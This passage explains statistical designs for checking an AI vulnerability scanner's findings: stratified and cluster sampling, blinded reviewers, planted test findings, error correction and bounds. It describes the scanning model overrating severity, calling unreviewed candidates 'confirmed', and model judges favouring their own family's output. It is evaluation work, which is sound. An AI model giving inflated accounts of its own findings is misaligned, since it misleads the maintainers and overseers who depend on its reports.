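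For a check with several uses, sampling 200 severe findings and 400 others is a good compromise. The margin of error for the whole list is only slightly wider than the narrowest possible, and the margin for the severe group shrinks from 5.4 points to 4.1. The parties should choose the split and the question it is meant to answer before drawing the sample.

Reviews may also take more time or money in one group than in another. *Stratified Sampling* gives a version of the rule that divides NₕSₕ by the square root of the time or money needed per review. If severe findings took four times as long to check as the others, the severe group's share of the reviews would fall from 19% to 11%.

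Wrong assumptions about the rates can make Neyman allocation less precise than a simple random sample, though they do not bias the estimate. A planner who expected 99% of the severe findings and 50% of the others to be real would assign only 41 reviews to the severe group. If the true rate were 80% in both groups, the margin of error for the whole list would be 4.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a simple random sample of the same size. Proportional allocation is safer when the rates are very uncertain.

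### Checking every critical finding

The checker can put findings that are too important to leave to chance in a separate group and examine all of them. The European regulation calls this group an "exhaustive stratum", and auditors typically use it for the largest payments. Each item in the group has a selection probability of 1, so it represents only itself and adds no sampling error.

In the example with 200 critical findings, checking them all leaves 400 reviews for the rest of the list. Neyman allocation then assigns 76 to the findings rated high and 324 to the medium and low ones. The margin for the whole list widens from 3.3 points to 4.0. In return, the checker can say exactly how many of the 200 critical findings the reviewers judged real, which many readers will care about more than the total.

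The weights matter even more in this design because the 200 critical findings make up a third of the reviews but less than 1% of the list. If the checker pooled all 600 results without weighting them, the critical findings would have far too much influence on the overall rate.

### Severity points and monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors use monetary-unit sampling to give important items a higher chance of selection without dividing the list into groups. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much of €10 million in recorded spending is wrong. The auditor treats every euro as an item, selects every 100,000th euro after a random starting point, and examines the invoices that contain the 100 selected euros. An invoice for €50,000 has a 50% chance of selection, and one for €500 has a 0.5% chance. An invoice for more than €100,000 is certain to be selected.

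The European Commission calls this selection with "probability proportional to size". Its regulation requires auditors to examine all units larger than the interval, which form an exhaustive stratum. They then calculate a new interval for the remaining spending and use it to select the rest of the sample.

A checker can replace euros with severity points. Suppose a critical finding gets 10 points, a high one 5, and a medium or low one 1. With 200 critical findings on the May list, the total is 48,827 points, so 600 reviews means one selection every 81.4 points. The checker lines up the findings by their points, picks a random starting point within the first 81.4, and selects the finding there and at every 81.4 points after it.

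| Severity | Findings | Chance of selection | Expected reviews | Findings each review stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 200 | 12.3% | 25 | 8.1 |
| High | 6,002 | 6.1% | 369 | 16.3 |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | 1.2% | 207 | 81.4 |

From this sample, the checker can estimate the share of *findings* that are real by using the Horvitz–Thompson weights in the last column. The margin is about 4.6 percentage points, wider than under any plan in the earlier table, because relatively few reviews go to the largest group. The checker can also estimate the share of severity *points* that belong to real findings. This estimate is the unweighted share of checked findings that are real, because findings with more points already had a higher chance of selection. With the assumed rates of 90% and 70%, it would be about 83%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points.

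Auditors care about the second kind of estimate because they want to know how much money is wrong, not how many invoices. This estimate is harder to interpret for vulnerabilities because nobody can show that a critical flaw is worth exactly ten minor ones, whereas a euro is worth the same on every invoice. The points also depend on the model's own ratings. A report that uses this method should therefore publish the points and the weighted share of findings beside the result.

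### Findings from the same project

All these designs draw findings individually. Reviewers may prefer to select projects first and check several findings in each, because they have to install the software and learn how it works before they can judge any finding in it. Statisticians call this cluster sampling. It saves time, but each additional finding from the same project provides less new information.

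Findings from one project often share a cause. CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about GPAC, 4,827 of them because GPAC's code did not check whether certain functions had returned a valid result. Li and colleagues explain that, by the project's own conventions, these functions always return one, so the missing checks were harmless. A reviewer who had worked this out would learn almost nothing from checking another hundred of these warnings.

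The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how alike the verdicts within a project are. It is 0 if two findings from the same project are no more alike than two from different projects, and 1 if the findings in each project are either all real or all false. If a quarter of all findings are false, even a ρ of 0.1 means that the chance of a false finding rises from 25% to 32.5% when another finding from the same project is false.

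The design effect shows how much the correlation increases the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. With m findings from each project, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 findings per project and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. A check of 600 findings in 30 projects is therefore only as precise as a simple random sample of 600/2.9, or about 207. On the May list, the margin of error would grow from 3.4 points to 5.9. A checker who used the ordinary formula would report a "95%" interval that contained the true rate only about 75% of the time. If the correlation were 1, the 600 reviews would be only as precise as a simple random sample of 30.

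Checking fewer findings in more projects reduces the design effect but adds preparation time. Suppose reviewers need eight hours to prepare each project and two hours to check each finding. The table shows three ways to divide 1,440 hours.

| Findings per project | Projects | Findings checked | Design effect | Equivalent simple random sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 144 | 1.0 | 144 | 7.0 points |
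| 6 | 72 | 432 | 1.5 | 288 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 2.9 | 207 | 5.9 points |

The best number of findings per project is √((cost per project / cost per finding) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), which here is √(4 × 9) = 6. The checker has to guess ρ beforehand, perhaps from a pilot, and can estimate it from the results afterwards.

Some projects probably also have far more candidates than others. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, so the list averaged at most about 23 candidates per project. Of the 95 CVE numbers listed on Anthropic's dashboard in November, 37 belong to three projects: the cryptography library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice.

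If the checker gave every project the same chance of selection and then drew 20 findings from each selected project, findings in small projects would be more likely to be drawn than those in large ones. One solution is to select projects with probability proportional to their number of findings. A project with 200 findings is then ten times as likely to be selected as one with 20, but each of its findings is a tenth as likely to be drawn once the project is selected. Every finding has the same overall probability of being drawn, so the checker can use the share of sampled findings that are real as the estimate, without weights. The checker can merge projects with fewer than 20 findings into groups before the draw.

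The checker should calculate the margin from how much the results vary between projects, instead of treating the 600 verdicts as independent. The number of projects then matters as much as the number of findings, so a report on a clustered check should state both.

### Adding targeted checks to random ones

Experienced reviewers will notice findings that look wrong, such as a report that describes code the project doesn't contain. These are worth checking because a random sample may miss them. But the results are weak evidence about the rest of the list, since the reviewers chose these findings for looking suspicious.

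Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, address the same problem in another kind of check. They want outside auditors to test whether staff at leading AI companies still understand the code, now that AI writes most of it. The auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. A failure would halt any release that depends on the work until the staff fixed the problem.

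The auditors could choose work because it is important, or because people seem to have barely reviewed it. Bodkin and colleagues also want them to select some work at random, or by stratified sampling across the company's units, so that they can follow trends. If 40% of targeted audits failed in one quarter and 25% in the next, the drop could mean that staff understand their work better or that the auditors have become worse at spotting problems. A random portion drawn by the same rule each quarter avoids this ambiguity.

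The proposal also bars auditors from dropping cases that were selected at random. They may drop a targeted case if the risk seems low after they read the background material, provided they write down why. If they could drop random cases too, they would tend to remove the ones that looked sound, and the failure rate among the rest would be too high. The reports would also present random and targeted audits separately.

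Random selection alone can take many audits to uncover a rare problem. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many are needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They conclude that at low failure rates, auditors need warning signs to find problems early. The figures assume that failures are independent. If failures cluster in a few teams and auditors examine several pieces of work from each team they visit, they will need more audits than the table shows. No company has tried the proposal yet.

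A checker of vulnerability findings can divide the work in the same way. Suppose reviewers check 600 findings. They draw 500 by simple random sampling, and 377 of those, or 75.4%, are real. They pick the other 100 by hand because they look suspicious, and only 30 of those are real. Pooling the two groups gives 407 real findings out of 600, or 68%, which is too low because the reviewers went looking for false findings. The estimate for the whole list should come from the random sample alone, including any findings in it that also look suspicious.

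Reviewers can include the targeted findings in the estimate in two ways, both of which require a decision before the draw. They can choose their 100 findings first and make them an exhaustive stratum, which the European regulation allows for items selected by professional judgement. They then draw the random sample from the remaining 22,919 findings. If 30 of the targeted findings and 75.4% of the random sample are real, the estimate is 30 + 0.754 × 22,919, or about 17,310 real findings. The targeted findings hardly affect the total because their results are not extrapolated to other findings.

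Alternatively, the reviewers can flag suspicious findings and give them a higher chance of selection. Suppose they flag 1,000, and the checker draws 100 of these at random, along with 500 of the remaining 22,019. Each checked finding then represents 10 findings on the list if it was flagged and about 44 if it was not. If 30 of the 100 flagged findings and 385 of the 500 others are real, the estimate is 300 + 16,955, or 75% of the list. This plan helps the checker find more false items and shows how good the reviewers' suspicions are. Here, 70% of the checked findings that were flagged were false, compared with 23% of the others.

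## Judging each sampled finding and correcting for reviewers' errors

Reviewers make mistakes, and the choice of definition for a "real" finding can change the result far more than sampling error does. The estimates so far assume that every verdict is correct and that all reviewers and readers use the same definition.

The share of findings judged real depends on what counts as real. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published on daniel.haxx.se by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gives the maintainers' first verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described. The share of real findings is 91% if any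 bug counts, but 11% if only vulnerabilities do.

### Five tests of a finding

A reviewer can put at least five questions to a finding, and it may pass some of these tests and fail others.

| Test | Question | Typical reason for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Does the software misbehave as described? | The code does not work the way the model thought |
| Reachable | Could an attacker trigger the flaw in a realistic installation? | Another part of the program blocks the dangerous input |
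| New | Was the flaw unknown and unfixed on the agreed date? | Somebody had already reported it |
| Accepted | Does the maintainer regard it as a vulnerability and plan to fix it? | It falls outside the project's security policy |
| Severity | Is it as severe as the list states? | An attacker would need privileges that few people have |

A finding has to pass little more than the first test to count toward Anthropic's true-positive rate, because the rate includes known bugs and "won't fix" cases. Anthropic's dashboard notes that the company learns only later whether a maintainer plans to fix a bug, and that a firm may have misjudged some findings. Anthropic calls the number of true positives "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

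This broad definition works well for testing whether the model can recognise flaws, since the model may have found a bug by itself even if somebody else reported it first. It works less well for estimating how many unknown flaws an attacker could obtain. In August, Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer candidates wait for review, the more of them other people will find first.

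"Duplicate" also needs a definition. In Anthropic's glossary, a ledger entry marked "duplicate" is the same bug as another of the company's own findings. On the page for a published finding, the word means that the issue was already known or had been reported separately by someone else. A checker should remove the first kind from the count, but the second kind is a real finding that fails only on novelty.

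Adding the severity test lowers the rate. Anthropic's May update covers 1,752 candidates that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them real, but only 62.4% both real and of high or critical severity. Reviewers of a random sample should therefore record a separate verdict for each test and report a rate for each. The formulas for the margin of error apply to each rate.

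### Conflicting accounts of curl's first scan

An earlier scan of curl shows how a missing definition can lead to conflicting reports. In May 2026, curl's developers received an analysis by Mythos Preview that listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives, whereas Garrity counts one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives.

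Stenberg's own account, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), supports Garrity's version. Three of the five findings described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and his team judged a fourth "just a bug". Epoch AI's count is right only if a genuine bug with no effect on security counts as a false positive. The true-positive rate was one in five for vulnerabilities and two in five for bugs of any kind. The analysis also listed about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false positives.

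The model itself had labeled the five findings "confirmed". Someone with access to Mythos Preview had run the scan for curl, and the model had rechecked each finding against the source code. No outside firm had reviewed the results, so the five were candidates in the terms used here.

Neither scan supports an estimate for Anthropic's list. Each set contains everything that one scan reported as a vulnerability in one project, so neither is a sample from a longer list. Flaws are also unusually hard to find in curl, whose developers had already fixed 200 to 300 bugs in the previous eight to ten months with the help of other AI tools. The November batch leaves out the most serious flaw that OSS Scanner is known to have found in curl, a high-severity memory error that Luna Tong of Anthropic had reported separately.

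### Disagreements about severity

Maintainers rate findings as much less severe than Claude does. Among the ledger entries that had both ratings in August, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have moved at least 40% of these findings from the top two levels to a lower one. Garrity does not say how many findings he compared.

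These findings are not typical of the list. Maintainers rate only some findings, usually in a published advisory, so the comparison leaves out reports they have ignored or not yet reached. Reviewers also start with the findings that the model rates highest, which makes overrating easier to detect than underrating. Suppose a list has 1,000 severe and 1,000 minor findings, and the model misrates 10% of each. It then rates 1,000 findings as severe, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers who examine only those 1,000 will find the 100 overrated findings but none of the 100 that the model underrated.

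Echo, the software supply chain company, compared ratings for 27 of the model's findings. Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* describes the report containing the comparison, and Help Net Security gives the results. The second column of figures combines independent scores with the maintainers' ratings.

| Severity | Rated by Mythos Preview | Rated by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
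| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 findings. The model rated 13 too high and one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq, too low. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running long business processes, as critical because an attacker could control other users' work. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and MinIO rated it medium. That attack also required a powerful credential, and it only let the attacker read data. Source code alone rarely shows who holds such credentials or how people install the software.

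Echo's 27 findings were the ones, out of 23,019 candidates, that had both a published advisory and a CVE number by 22 May. They are probably the same 27 that Garrity found marked as fixed in the ledger in June. Flaws that maintainers patch and publish first may be easier to fix or belong to better-staffed projects. The 27 show that the model can badly misjudge severity, but they are too few and too unusual to show how often it does so across the list.

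Human experts disagree about severity too. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) derives a score from eight separate judgements, such as whether the attacker needs special privileges. NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), compares its judgements with those of other organisations. According to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/14/2026* (2026), NIST agreed with 243 of the 320 judgements (75.9%) that VulnCheck made about 40 vulnerabilities. For one flaw, VulnCheck assumed an attack over the network that needed no help from the user, while NIST assumed a local attack that needed the user's help. Some of the gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' may come from similar differences in assumptions. Garrity complains that outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic publishes the ratings without the judgements behind them.

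When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to the maintainer, who usually knows best how people use the software. But maintainers' standards vary between projects and change over time. curl's developers, overwhelmed by reports, are gradually tightening their standard for a low-severity vulnerability and now class more borderline cases as ordinary bugs. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports they received turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the OSS Scanner batch. Stenberg cautions that the stricter standard accounts for part of the difference.

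### A protocol for the reviewers

Because standards vary, the parties should write down the criteria before the sample is drawn. For each test, they should specify the software version and configuration, the kind of attacker to assume, the evidence reviewers need, and what reviewers should do if they cannot decide. They should also settle predictable disputes, such as whether a weakness already mentioned in the documentation can count as a vulnerability. Reviewers can try out the criteria on a few findings outside the sample.

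Reviewers should also work blind, without knowing the model's severity rating or any earlier verdict. A reviewer who reads that a flaw is "critical" or "confirmed" may look for reasons to agree. Anthropic's descriptions of its triage do not mention blinding. On 2 November, the nine most recent ledger entries with ratings all showed "high" from both Claude and the reviewing firm. This could mean that Claude's ratings are accurate or that the firms tend to adopt them, and only blinded reviews can show which. A coordinator can remove the ratings from each report before passing it on.

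Two people should independently judge a random part of the sample, say 100 of 300 findings. Suppose both call 85 of the 100 real and 5 false, and they disagree about the other 10, with each reviewer calling 5 of those real. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds good, but two reviewers who each called 90% of findings real at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

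Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The value is low because the reviewers often disagree about which findings are false. Of the 15 findings that at least one reviewer called false, both reviewers called only five false. A report should publish the four counts as well as kappa, because kappa falls when nearly all findings are real, even if reviewers are just as careful.

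A third reviewer then adjudicates the disagreements without knowing who gave which verdict. Including a few findings that the first two reviewers agreed on keeps the adjudicator from assuming every case is doubtful. If the adjudicator can't decide either, the checker can report a range, as with findings the developer withholds. For flaws that don't need to stay secret, the discussion can be public. The curl project, for example, now assesses suspected low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on GitHub, where anyone can comment, and its maintainers will reconsider a verdict if someone makes a convincing objection.

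### Planting findings with known answers

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so the checker can measure how often reviewers err by planting findings whose status it already knows among the sampled ones. The share of planted real findings that reviewers confirm is their sensitivity, and the share of planted false findings they reject is their specificity. The reviewers know the checker has planted some findings, but not which ones or how many. The checker leaves the planted findings out of the estimate for the list.

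Planted false findings have to resemble the model's own mistakes, or reviewers will spot them too easily. Liu and Böhme (2026) describe such mistakes in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. Their tool, Creed, uses a language model to examine one function, a self-contained piece of code, at a time. They inspected the first finding Creed reported for each of 50 functions and judged 13 of these findings false. In ten of the 13, the function looked unsafe by itself, but other code in the program prevented the problem. In the other three, Creed had missed a safeguard inside the function. Most planted findings should therefore describe code that looks dangerous until the reviewer reads the code around it.

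Another method is to pair a genuine report with a version of the software in which the maintainer has fixed the flaw. Liu and Böhme tested detection tools on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. One tool, Creed, correctly explained the known flaw in 39 of the 50 vulnerable functions, but for six of those it also reported the flaw in the repaired version. A genuine report on an older, unrepaired version can serve as a planted real finding if the flaw is obscure enough that reviewers won't recognise it.

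Ordinary control items are useful even when nobody knows the right answer in advance, because they show how often reviewers find fault with items that had not been flagged. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied a benchmark for systems that turn questions into database queries. An AI audit had flagged some of the benchmark's reference answers as possibly defective. Two experts, who did not know which items the AI had flagged, judged 54.8% of the flagged items defective, along with 20.0% of an unflagged comparison group.

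### Correcting the estimate for known error rates

Once the checker knows the reviewers' error rates, it can correct the result with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. Reviewers confirm a share Se (the sensitivity) of the real findings and wrongly confirm a share 1 − Sp of the false ones, where Sp is the specificity. If p is the true share of real findings, the share that they confirm is

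a = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 70% confirm 270 of 300 sampled findings, or 90%. The corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60/0.68, or about 88%, which is roughly 265 real findings in the sample. The reviewers mistakenly rejected about 5 of these and confirmed about 11 of the 35 false ones.

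The correction depends heavily on specificity, as the table shows for the same 90% confirmed and a sensitivity of 98%.

| Specificity | Corrected true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 10% | 0% |

In the last row, reviewers would confirm 90% of the findings even if every one were false, so their verdicts are no evidence that the list is accurate.

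Anthropic's dashboard doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of the firms that confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November. If their sensitivity were 98% and their specificity 70%, the corrected rate would be 94.4%, because the two kinds of error would almost cancel out. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 40%, it would be 90%. This correction applies only to the findings the firms reviewed and can't correct for how those findings were chosen.

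Correcting the estimate makes it less precise. Even if the checker knew both error rates exactly, the margin in the example would grow from 3.4 percentage points to 5.0, because the formula divides the sampling error by 0.68. But the checker has to estimate those rates, and with 50 planted real findings and 50 planted false ones, the margin is about 7.4 points. Most of the additional uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, because most of the listed findings are real and a small change in sensitivity affects many of them. A checker with a limited budget should therefore plant real findings as well as false ones.

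The formula also assumes that reviewers judge planted findings as accurately as the others. If the planted false findings are too easy to spot, the measured specificity will be too high, and the corrected rate usually will be too. When nearly all findings pass, the corrected rate can exceed 100%. If it does, the checker should report 100% with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the error rates.

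### Using a model as the first reviewer

Human reviews are expensive, but a language model could judge all 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's November list. That would eliminate sampling error and leave only the model's own errors, whose size is unknown. People can measure these errors by checking a random subset of the model's verdicts. Statisticians call this combination of model verdicts and human checks prediction-powered inference, and survey statisticians have long used a similar method called the difference estimator.

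Each verdict counts as 1 for real and 0 for false. The estimate is

p̂ = J + D

where J is the share of the whole list that the model accepts, and D is the average of the human verdict minus the model's verdict over the findings that people checked. Suppose the model accepts 88% of the list, and people check 400 findings drawn at random:

| | People: real | People: false |
|---|---|---|
| Model: real | 324 | 28 |
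| Model: false | 12 | 36 |

People accepted 4 percentage points fewer of the 400 sampled findings than the model did, because they rejected 28 that it had accepted and accepted 12 that it had rejected. The estimate is therefore 88% − 4%, or 84%. Because the 400 findings were chosen at random, the average difference in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference for the whole list, however often the model is wrong.

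The model's verdicts help because they show whether the sample happened to contain unusually many or few false findings. If it contained more than usual, the model might accept only 86% of the sample and people 82%. Human checks alone would then give an estimate of 82%. The combined method would still give 84%, because the human acceptance rate was again 4 percentage points below the model's.

The 95% margin is 1.96√((d − D²)/n), where d is the share of checked findings on which the human and model judgments differ. Here they differ on 40 of the 400, or 10%, which gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points. Human checks alone would give a margin of 3.6 points, and reducing it to 3.1 would take about 546 checks instead of 400. With 5% disagreement, the margin using the model would fall to 2.2 points. With 20%, it would rise to 4.4, and the checker would do better to use human checks alone. In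 this example, the two methods give the same margin when disagreement is a little under 14%.

The checker can refine this method by multiplying each of the model's verdicts, in both J and D, by a factor estimated from the human checks, which gives less weight to a less reliable model. In the example, the best factor is about 0.67, which reduces the margin to 2.9 points. With a large enough sample, this version is rarely worse than using the human checks alone.

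The checker should fix the model version and its instructions before seeing any human verdicts. Otherwise, someone could adjust the instructions until the model agreed with the human reviewers on those 400 findings, and the measured difference would no longer apply to the rest of the list. The method also assumes the human verdicts are correct. If the reviewers have the error rates from the earlier example, the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers the 84% to about 79%.

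### How closely automatic judges match people

Recent tests of model judges on vulnerability reports are encouraging. Li and colleagues estimated that Codex was nearly always right. Liu and Böhme used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether a tool's finding matched a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security judged 50 random findings without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with each other every time and with the model on 48 of the 50. In both disagreements, the model had rejected a finding that the students considered a match.

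With only 50 findings, the exact 95% interval for that agreement runs from 86% to 99.5%. The task was also easier than judging new candidates, because the model could read the official description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Most findings in the study did not match the known flaw, so even a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students most of the time. Liu and Böhme partly addressed this by checking every match that GPT-5.4 accepted in the main evaluation, and they found only one wrong match.

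Automatic checks can do much worse, even when they run the code. Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested two programs that compare the result of a generated database query with that of a reference query. One uses a single database and accepts too many wrong answers, while the other uses several databases and is stricter. Where human experts agreed with each other, each program matched their judgment on only 74% to 80% of answers. The stricter program still accepted wrong answers and also rejected many that were not wrong. For two AI systems, the experts judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, and most of the answers it rejected not to be wrong.

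The choice of checking program also affected a safety guarantee. Liu and colleagues set the two systems to decline questions when their confidence was low, so that they would answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly. They used the more lenient program to decide which answers were wrong. Experts judged that the systems answered 20.0% and 17.2% of questions wrongly.

Using a judge related to the model that produced the findings is especially risky, because models tend to favour output from their own family. For this reason, Liu and Böhme chose GPT-5.4 as the judge when testing tools that ran on Claude. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they used checking programs' comparisons to calculate confidence scores for answers. In all 16 cases, the scores looked better when the same program also judged the answers.

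Claude has already filtered its own reports on Anthropic's list, so the false findings that remain are likely to be ones it mistakes for real ones. If Claude also judged the findings, it would probably accept many of these. People checking a random subset would discover the errors and correct the estimate, though using Claude as the judge would then save them little work. Without the human checks, Claude's high acceptance rate would look like independent confirmation.

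## What a sample chosen by the developer shows

The outside firms reviewed findings that were selected through Anthropic's queue, not at random. To generalize from the firms' verdicts, a reader has to consider how the queue worked and how much the unreviewed findings could differ from the reviewed ones.

### Four ways of picking findings

| Selection rule | Likely error in the true-positive rate | Reason |
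|---|---|---|
| Most severe first | Too high or too low | Severe flaws may come with a working attack, but a false report can also sound severe |
| Easiest to reproduce first | Too high | Findings that are hard to reproduce are more likely to be false |
| Best examples | Too high, often 100% | The developer already knows that these are real |
| Whatever reviewers have time to finish | Usually too high | Quick confirmations enter the count while doubtful cases wait |

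Selecting findings that are easy to reproduce can greatly raise the share that reviewers confirm as real, because automatic tools can confirm memory errors but not logic bugs, where the code runs normally but permits something it should forbid. Suppose each type makes up half of a list, and 98% of the memory errors but only 60% of the logic bugs are real. Then 79% of the whole list is real. If memory errors make up 90% of the findings reviewed, however, the reviewers will report 94.2%, which happens to match Anthropic's November figure.

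Choosing the best examples is harmless if the developer also publishes the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write an attack for each, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The researchers described the two attacks they thought best demonstrated the model's abilities. Readers couldn't learn the success rate from those two alone, but they can from the other numbers.

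These rules can also operate together. A queue may be sorted by severity while its reviewers put off whatever they can't reproduce, and outsiders would know only about the sorting.

### Severity first in Anthropic's queue

Anthropic has said that it handles severe findings first. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they sent the highest-severity bugs to professional reviewers. For a search of FreeBSD, they instructed the model to write attacks so that staff could submit the most severe bugs. In November, Anthropic still described critical and high-severity findings as the priority on its dashboard.

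In the May figures, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical, or 28%. The dashboard gave a total of 1,900 reviews, which leaves about 148 for the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings, or 0.9%. Reviewers were therefore about 32 times as likely to assess a candidate rated high or critical as one with a lower rating.

The figure of 148 is approximate because the two published counts may not cover the same reviews. The dashboard attributes its 1,900 reviews to outside firms, while the 1,752 includes a small number that Anthropic assessed itself. If 20 of those were missing from the 1,900, the lower-rated candidates would have had 168 reviews. With either figure, reviewers had seen about one in a hundred of the lower-rated candidates, which made up 73% of the list.

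Many lower-rated findings bypassed the reviewers. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed bugs to maintainers who had asked for them, and the model had rated only 175 of these as high or critical.

### The April projection

When Anthropic announced the model in April, Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. The model had rated their severity itself, and the evidence for trusting its ratings was a set of 198 reports that contractors had reviewed. The contractors' ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of those reports and were within one severity level in 98%. The researchers wrote that there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones "if these results hold consistently for our remaining findings".

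The sample was weak because the 198 reviews came from the top of the queue. Tom's Hardware objected to the small number of reviews, but a random sample of 198 would have been large enough, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 84% to 93% for the agreement rate.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made a different criticism, that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and did not know how often the model flagged sound code. This is a fair criticism of the 89% figure, which measures agreement on severity rather than the true-positive rate. The April article does not explain how it counted reports that reviewers judged false.

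### The May projection

The next projection used a stricter measure, the share of candidates confirmed as both real and severe. Reviewers had examined 1,752 candidates rated high or critical and confirmed 1,094 of them, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 candidates with those ratings and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities (1,094/1,752 × 6,202 ≈ 3,873).

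The 62.4% looks like a collapse from 89%, but the two figures measure different things.

| Reviewer's verdict | April measure | May measure |
|---|---|---|
| Real, same severity level | Success | Success |
| Real, critical lowered to high | Failure | Success |
| Real, high lowered to medium | Failure | Failure |
| False | Not explained | Failure |
| Result | 89% of 198 | 62.4% of 1,752 |

A fairer comparison counts only the 1,587 real findings, of which 69% kept a high or critical rating. If all 198 reports in April had such ratings, at least 89% of them kept one, so the model's ratings held up much less well in the larger group. The 1,752 presumably include the original 198. In that case, reviewers confirmed at most 918 of the other 1,554 (59%) as severe. The condition Anthropic attached to its April projection failed within seven weeks.

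The claim of "thousands" held despite the failure. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 severe vulnerabilities, so a total of 2,000 would require only 906 more, or about one in five of the 4,450 unreviewed candidates rated high or critical. A total of 3,900 would require reviewers to confirm those candidates at the same rate as the reviewed ones. At half that rate, the total would be about 2,500. The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out any severe flaws that the model rated medium or low.

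The November dashboard compares the model's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings on the public ledger, all of which Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report. The ratings matched exactly on 88.0% of these findings and were within one level on 97.9%. By the May measure, the firms confirmed 1,373 of the 1,430 findings that the model had rated high or critical, or 96%. Agreement therefore appears to have recovered, but most of the earlier downgrades are evidently missing from the comparison. By May, reviewers had already judged 493 findings real but less severe than high, while the November comparison contains only 57 that the firms downgraded from high or critical. Revised ratings and the removal of duplicates may explain part of the difference.

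Even in this favourable group, the model overcounted critical flaws, although its ratings matched the firms' 88% of the time. It rated 302 findings as critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56%. The firms raised another 19 findings to critical, for a total of 189, so the model's count was 60% too high. The high rate of agreement across all levels therefore does not support a projection of "over a thousand" critical vulnerabilities, which needs the agreement rate for critical findings.

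### Bounds that need no assumptions

A reader can bound the failure rate without guessing how the unreviewed findings compare with the reviewed ones, by counting the unreviewed findings first as all failures and then as all successes. The same method works for findings that a developer withholds. The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds for data with missing answers.

In May, 4,450 candidates rated high or critical had not been reviewed. The total number of severe vulnerabilities was therefore between 1,094, if none of these candidates was one, and 5,544, if all of them were. Anthropic's figure of 3,900 is well inside this range, and so is 1,500.

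The same calculation for the share of all candidates that are real gives:

| Date | If no unreviewed candidate is real | If every unreviewed candidate is real |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,726 / 23,019 = 7.5% | 22,845 / 23,019 = 99.2% |
| 2 November 2026 | 6,009 / 37,966 = 15.8% | 37,599 / 37,966 = 99.0% |

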